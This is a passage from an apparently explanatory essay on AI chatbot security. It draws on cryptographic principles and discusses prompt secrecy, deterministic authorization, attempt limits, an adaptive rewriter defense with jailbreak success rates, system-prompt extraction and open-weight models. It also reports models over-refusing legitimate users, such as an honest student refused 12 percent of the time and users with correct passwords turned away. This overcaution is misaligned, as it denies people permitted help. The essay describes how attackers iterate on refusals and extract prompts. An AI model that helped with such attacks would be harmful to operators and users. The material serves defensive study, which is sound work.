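Krawczyk's proof covers a receiver that checks a message's tag to verify who wrote it before decrypting anything. The check is exact and doesn't depend on what the message says.

An AI service can check identity in the same way. It can require a login before a request reaches the model, or accept only documents with a valid digital signature from a known supplier. Meta plans to fix its support assistant similarly, by checking the email address before any reset begins.

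Whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning, so a check has to read the text to decide. A safety classifier that screens requests is another model, so it can make mistakes, and an attacker can study its verdicts. The cryptographic rule also assumes that the attacker lacks the key, but a chatbot's attacker may be a paying customer with a valid login, and a signed document may still contain text that misleads the model.

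### Secrets kept out of the model's reach

AI systems provide good evidence for this rule. In Lee and Lee's experiment with trade records, software that deleted the protected fields kept them out of the data for the model every time, while an instruction in the prompt never did. OWASP advises developers to keep passwords, database names, user roles and permission structures out of system prompts and store them in systems that the model does not directly access.

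The travel planner that exposed its mapping service key would need only a small change. The model would request a map of Lisbon from ordinary software, which would add the key, contact the mapping service, and return only the map. An attacker could still run up the developer's bill by requesting thousands of maps, but could not copy the key and use it elsewhere.

A developer can delete a line from a system prompt in a minute, but has to change the model to remove something it learned in training. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution*. The document was not in the system prompt, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training. Developers would also have to change the model to remove dangerous knowledge like the information in the GAO tests, which was already public.

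### Authorization by ordinary code

The Princeton test calls, the Clorox lawsuit and the Instagram breach all involved resets or transfers without an adequate check. In PasswordEval, even the language models that never leaked information often turned away people with the right password. OWASP tells developers not to leave authorization to a language model, because such checks need to be deterministic and auditable. A deterministic check always gives the same result for the same input, so a developer who has tried a wrong email address knows what will happen when an attacker enters it.

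OWASP also recommends that, when an AI agent's tasks need different levels of access, the developer use several agents and give each only the privileges it needs. In the shop, one agent might answer questions and read the status of the logged-in customer's orders, while another could request refunds. An attacker who manipulated the first agent could learn about an order but not obtain any money, and the payment software would still check the second agent's requests against the $50 limit.

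Ordinary code can also be wrong, as Meta's was by its own account, but a mistake that happens every time is easier to find.

The rule applies only where a program can use records to decide what each person is allowed to have. A payment system can check the size of a refund, but no record shows whether someone asking about industrial chemicals intends to misuse the answer.

### Limits on repeated attempts

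A router can count failed attempts because it can check whether a PIN is correct. A chatbot's refusal is less reliable evidence of an attack, since the model may have refused a legitimate request. If a model refuses 12 percent of an honest student's requests, as in the cyber defense competition, the student will get about six refusals in 50 requests and be locked out by a limit of five.

A more generous limit could still help. The five defenses that Deep and colleagues tested individually looked fairly strong after 250 attempts, and some failed only after many more. But the limit has to take effect in time. One of the companies in the GAO tests suspended the investigators' account only after they had finished.

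Kaneko and colleagues designed a defense against attackers who keep revising a rejected request based on the replies. The defense learns from a series of similar requests instead of counting them. A small language model, the rewriter, rewords every request before the main model receives it. The researchers first trained the rewriter to recover the plain request behind a disguised one, then rewarded it when the main model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones well.

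The rewriter keeps learning while the service runs. Whenever the main model refuses a request, the system treats that request as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make refusals of similar requests more likely. An attacker may send many near-copies of one request, which could make the rewriter too specialized, so the system weakens any adjustment that points in the same direction as recent ones. Without this feature, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often.

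Kaneko and colleagues tested the defense on three models with up to five known attack methods. They left the method under test out of the rewriter's training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced a reply a safety classifier flagged as harmful, averaged over the methods:

| Model | No defense | Rewriter that had stopped learning | Rewriter that kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 43 | 28 |
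| OLMo 2 | 84 | 54 | 35 |
| Llama 3 | 94 | 55 | 32 |

Success rates for individual attack methods fell from 62–99 percent to 23–38 percent. Much of the improvement came from the rewriter's initial training, but continued learning prevented more than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. As an attack went on, the models' replies stayed close to refusals with the new defense, but gradually moved away from them with an existing defense that did not learn.

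Attacks still succeeded about a third of the time, which is far too often if one success does serious damage. Three other defenses, which use the model's internal calculations and do not learn during an attack, did almost as well. Attacks succeeded against them at most about five percentage points more often, and in a few comparisons slightly less often. The experiment shows that continued learning improves this rewriter, but it does not show that a good defense needs it. The rewriter does have a practical advantage, because a company can use it with a rented model whose internal calculations it cannot see.

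The costs to honest users looked small, but the researchers measured only some of them. They tested answer quality on harmless questions using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a good human-written answer. Lower scores are better:

| Model | No defense | Rewriter that had stopped learning | Rewriter that kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
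| Llama 3 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

Scores were slightly worse with continued learning than with the fixed rewriter, but still better than with no defense. For Llama 3, the improvement over no defense was not statistically significant. Continued learning added only a few milliseconds to the average reply. This figure excludes the time the rewriter itself takes, because both versions used it.

Kaneko and colleagues did not count how often the defense refused harmless requests. This matters because the system treats every refusal as a sign of a harmful request, so one mistaken refusal could make the next honest request on the same subject more likely to be refused. To limit this, the system penalizes large changes to the rewriter and mixes in examples from the earlier training, including harmless ones. The students in the cyber defense competition would still have been a hard test for it. The experiment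 also used a single rewriter for all requests. In a live service, one person's attack could make the answers stricter for everyone, much as a limit on failed logins can lock out an account's owner.

### Reasons for people who have proved their identity

NIST recommends showing detailed error messages only to designated people. The advice is sensible, but it is based on everyday engineering practice. None of the chatbot studies measured whether a separate channel for explanations reduces attacks or helps honest users.

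Some AI companies already treat verified customers differently. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two access tiers introduced in August 2026 for approved defenders, who use the models to find and fix security flaws with the system owner's authorization. Releasebot reports that both an organization and its individual users need approval to use GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model.

These programs give approved people more help but don't explain refusals more fully. They do address the problem the students had when they told the model they were authorized and it had no way to check. To add explanations, a developer could give each refusal a reference number that a verified customer's administrator could use to look up the cause. Web developers already have a standard format for such identifiers.

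Students, hobbyists and small organizations may struggle to get approval, although many of them have good reasons to ask. Verifying someone's identity also doesn't show that their purpose is good, and an attacker who takes over an approved account gets the explanations too.

### The case for openness

OWASP states in its 2025 entry on leaked system prompts that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to chatbots. Live applications leak their prompts at a high rate, so a defense that depends on hiding the prompt will probably fail.

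Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat apps in August 2024. In *Anthropic Release Notes*, Willison (2024) compares them to documentation that AI companies never thought to publish elsewhere. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, tells the model where to send people with questions about the company's API and what advice to give on writing prompts, which is of little use to an attacker.

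Anthropic has never published all of its system prompts. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic to release system prompts for Artifacts*, the first release left out the instructions for Artifacts, a feature that runs code beside the chat, and after researchers noticed, the company promised to add them. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that it now publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with web search, use unpublished versions.

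The company was more open about the document Weiss had extracted. In January 2026 it released the full text, known as Claude's constitution, under terms that let anyone reuse it. Willison notes that the constitution is more than ten times as long as the same model's published system prompt.

Fairness is another argument for openness. Someone who doesn't get a refund or the help they asked for needs to know why, so they can correct a mistake, appeal the decision or look for help elsewhere.

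A model's published rules reveal less about it than a blueprint reveals about a lock, because the rules describe what the developer wants the model to do. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals. In *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes OpenAI's similar warning that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

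Even a model that followed the published rules perfectly would sometimes be hard to predict. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a reader what the model should do in difficult cases. Models also have private instructions to follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the published document and any applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

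### The case for reticence

The argument for withholding details is that each one can make an attack easier, as reasoning traces did in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment and as the leaked prompt of the programming tool Windsurf reportedly did. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require developers to disclose such details, and many AI systems would not remain secure if they did.

Some security specialists also treat a system prompt as confidential. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026), an advisory in a database of software flaws, covers a bug in a chat application that let ordinary users read prompts set by an administrator. It rates the bug's severity as medium (6.5) and cites the same OWASP entry that advises against treating prompts as secrets. The two views can be reconciled, since an administrator may expect privacy for reasons other than stopping attackers, such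 as protecting a product from imitators.

Developers have a stronger reason to hide reasoning traces than to hide system prompts. A published system prompt reveals the design once, like a blueprint of the lock with lamps. The model writes a new reasoning trace for each request, and that trace, like the lamps, may show how close the request came to succeeding. Traces can also contain personal information that the final answer leaves out.

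### Where the two positions are compatible

A developer can publish the general rules and withhold how close a particular request came to passing. Kerckhoffs's principle supports publishing the rules, because attackers will probably learn them anyway. Uniform failure supports withholding the details of each refusal. Suppose a safety classifier gives every message a score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.5. The developer can explain what kinds of request the classifier blocks without revealing that a message scored 0.52. An honest user has little need for that number, and an attacker could use it to tell which changes brought the message closer to passing.

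The shop can safely tell customers that refunds above $50 need a manager, because its payment software enforces the rule. Under either position, passwords and customer records stay secret and out of the prompt.

The conflict remains where the refusal is the only safeguard, because a reason specific enough to help an honest person rephrase a request may also help an attacker. A reasonable compromise is for the model to name the subject it will not discuss, but not the detail that caused the refusal, so that an honest user knows to look elsewhere. This works less well for someone whose legitimate request resembles a harmful one, and that person may need the verified channel.

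Refusals that explain too little can also weaken security. Honest users who don't know why a request was rejected will reword it and try again, which makes them look like attackers. An operator who watches for repeated rewording then has more false alarms to investigate, and a defense that learns from refusals would also learn from these retries.

### Replies that vary and may be false

The ROBOT researchers could judge a server from its replies to five messages, with some retesting, because faulty software usually makes the same mistake every time. A language model takes longer to test. To be 95 percent confident that a model leaks a secret in fewer than one in a thousand replies to a given kind of request, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a leak. The result covers only that kind of request, and the developer has to repeat the work when the model changes.

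Unreliable replies also slow attackers down, but an attacker can repeat a question and take the majority answer, or try a password to see whether it works. Honest users are less likely to repeat a question or check the answer, so a false explanation may mislead them more. If a chatbot tells a customer that the shop never gives refunds, the customer may just leave.

### No agreed definition of security

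Chosen-ciphertext security gives cryptographers a precise goal, because the attacker may submit anything for decryption except one exact string of bits. Researchers who disagree about whether a scheme meets that goal can therefore look for a proof or an attack.

AI developers have no agreed definition that serves this purpose. A rule that let an attacker ask anything except one forbidden question would not work, because people can ask for the same information in many ways, or assemble it from replies that each look harmless. Even after an attack, experts may disagree about whether it succeeded. GAO and OpenAI, for example, judged ChatGPT's replies by different standards, and neither standard is obviously wrong.

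The definition of a refusal is just as unsettled, and Gondil's results for GPT-5.2 depended heavily on whether he counted partial refusals.

Researchers can define security for narrower tasks. The method demonstrated on GPT-2 small works because the researchers can list every possible secret in advance, but nobody can list every harmful answer. Developers trying to prevent harmful answers therefore have to rely on tests, which cover only the attacks that somebody has tried.

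### Explanation as part of the product

A login page can work well without telling people why their login failed, but explanation is much of what people want from a chatbot, and they need to know what it can do before they rely on it. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A developer therefore can't reduce leaks simply by making the model say less about everything. That would also fail honest users, as GPT-4o did under pressure in PasswordEval. Most explanations can't help an attacker, because they concern recipes, invoices or other subjects with nothing to protect. The developer can limit caution to the few subjects where a detail would help an attacker, provided the system can recognize them.

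### Models that anyone can download

The developers of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 let people download the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run a private copy and ask it any number of questions. The developer has no account to suspend and no log to read. The person running the copy can also see every reasoning trace and leave out the safety classifier or a rewriter like the one Kaneko and colleagues built. So identical refusals, limits on attempts and private explanations give the developer no protection.

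Access to a model's weights also makes other kinds of attack possible. One of the five methods in the rewriter experiment needs access to a model's internal calculations, so Kaneko and colleagues could use it on OLMo 2 and Llama 3 but not on GPT-4o mini. The three defenses that use internal calculations depend on the same access, but defenders can't make other people install them.

A model's learned refusals have no secret key in Kerckhoffs's sense, so anyone with the weights has the whole defense. The rules about secrets and authorization still work because they depend on things outside the model. If a bank builds its assistant on a downloadable model, attackers can practice on an identical copy, but that copy does not contain customers' records and cannot move their money.
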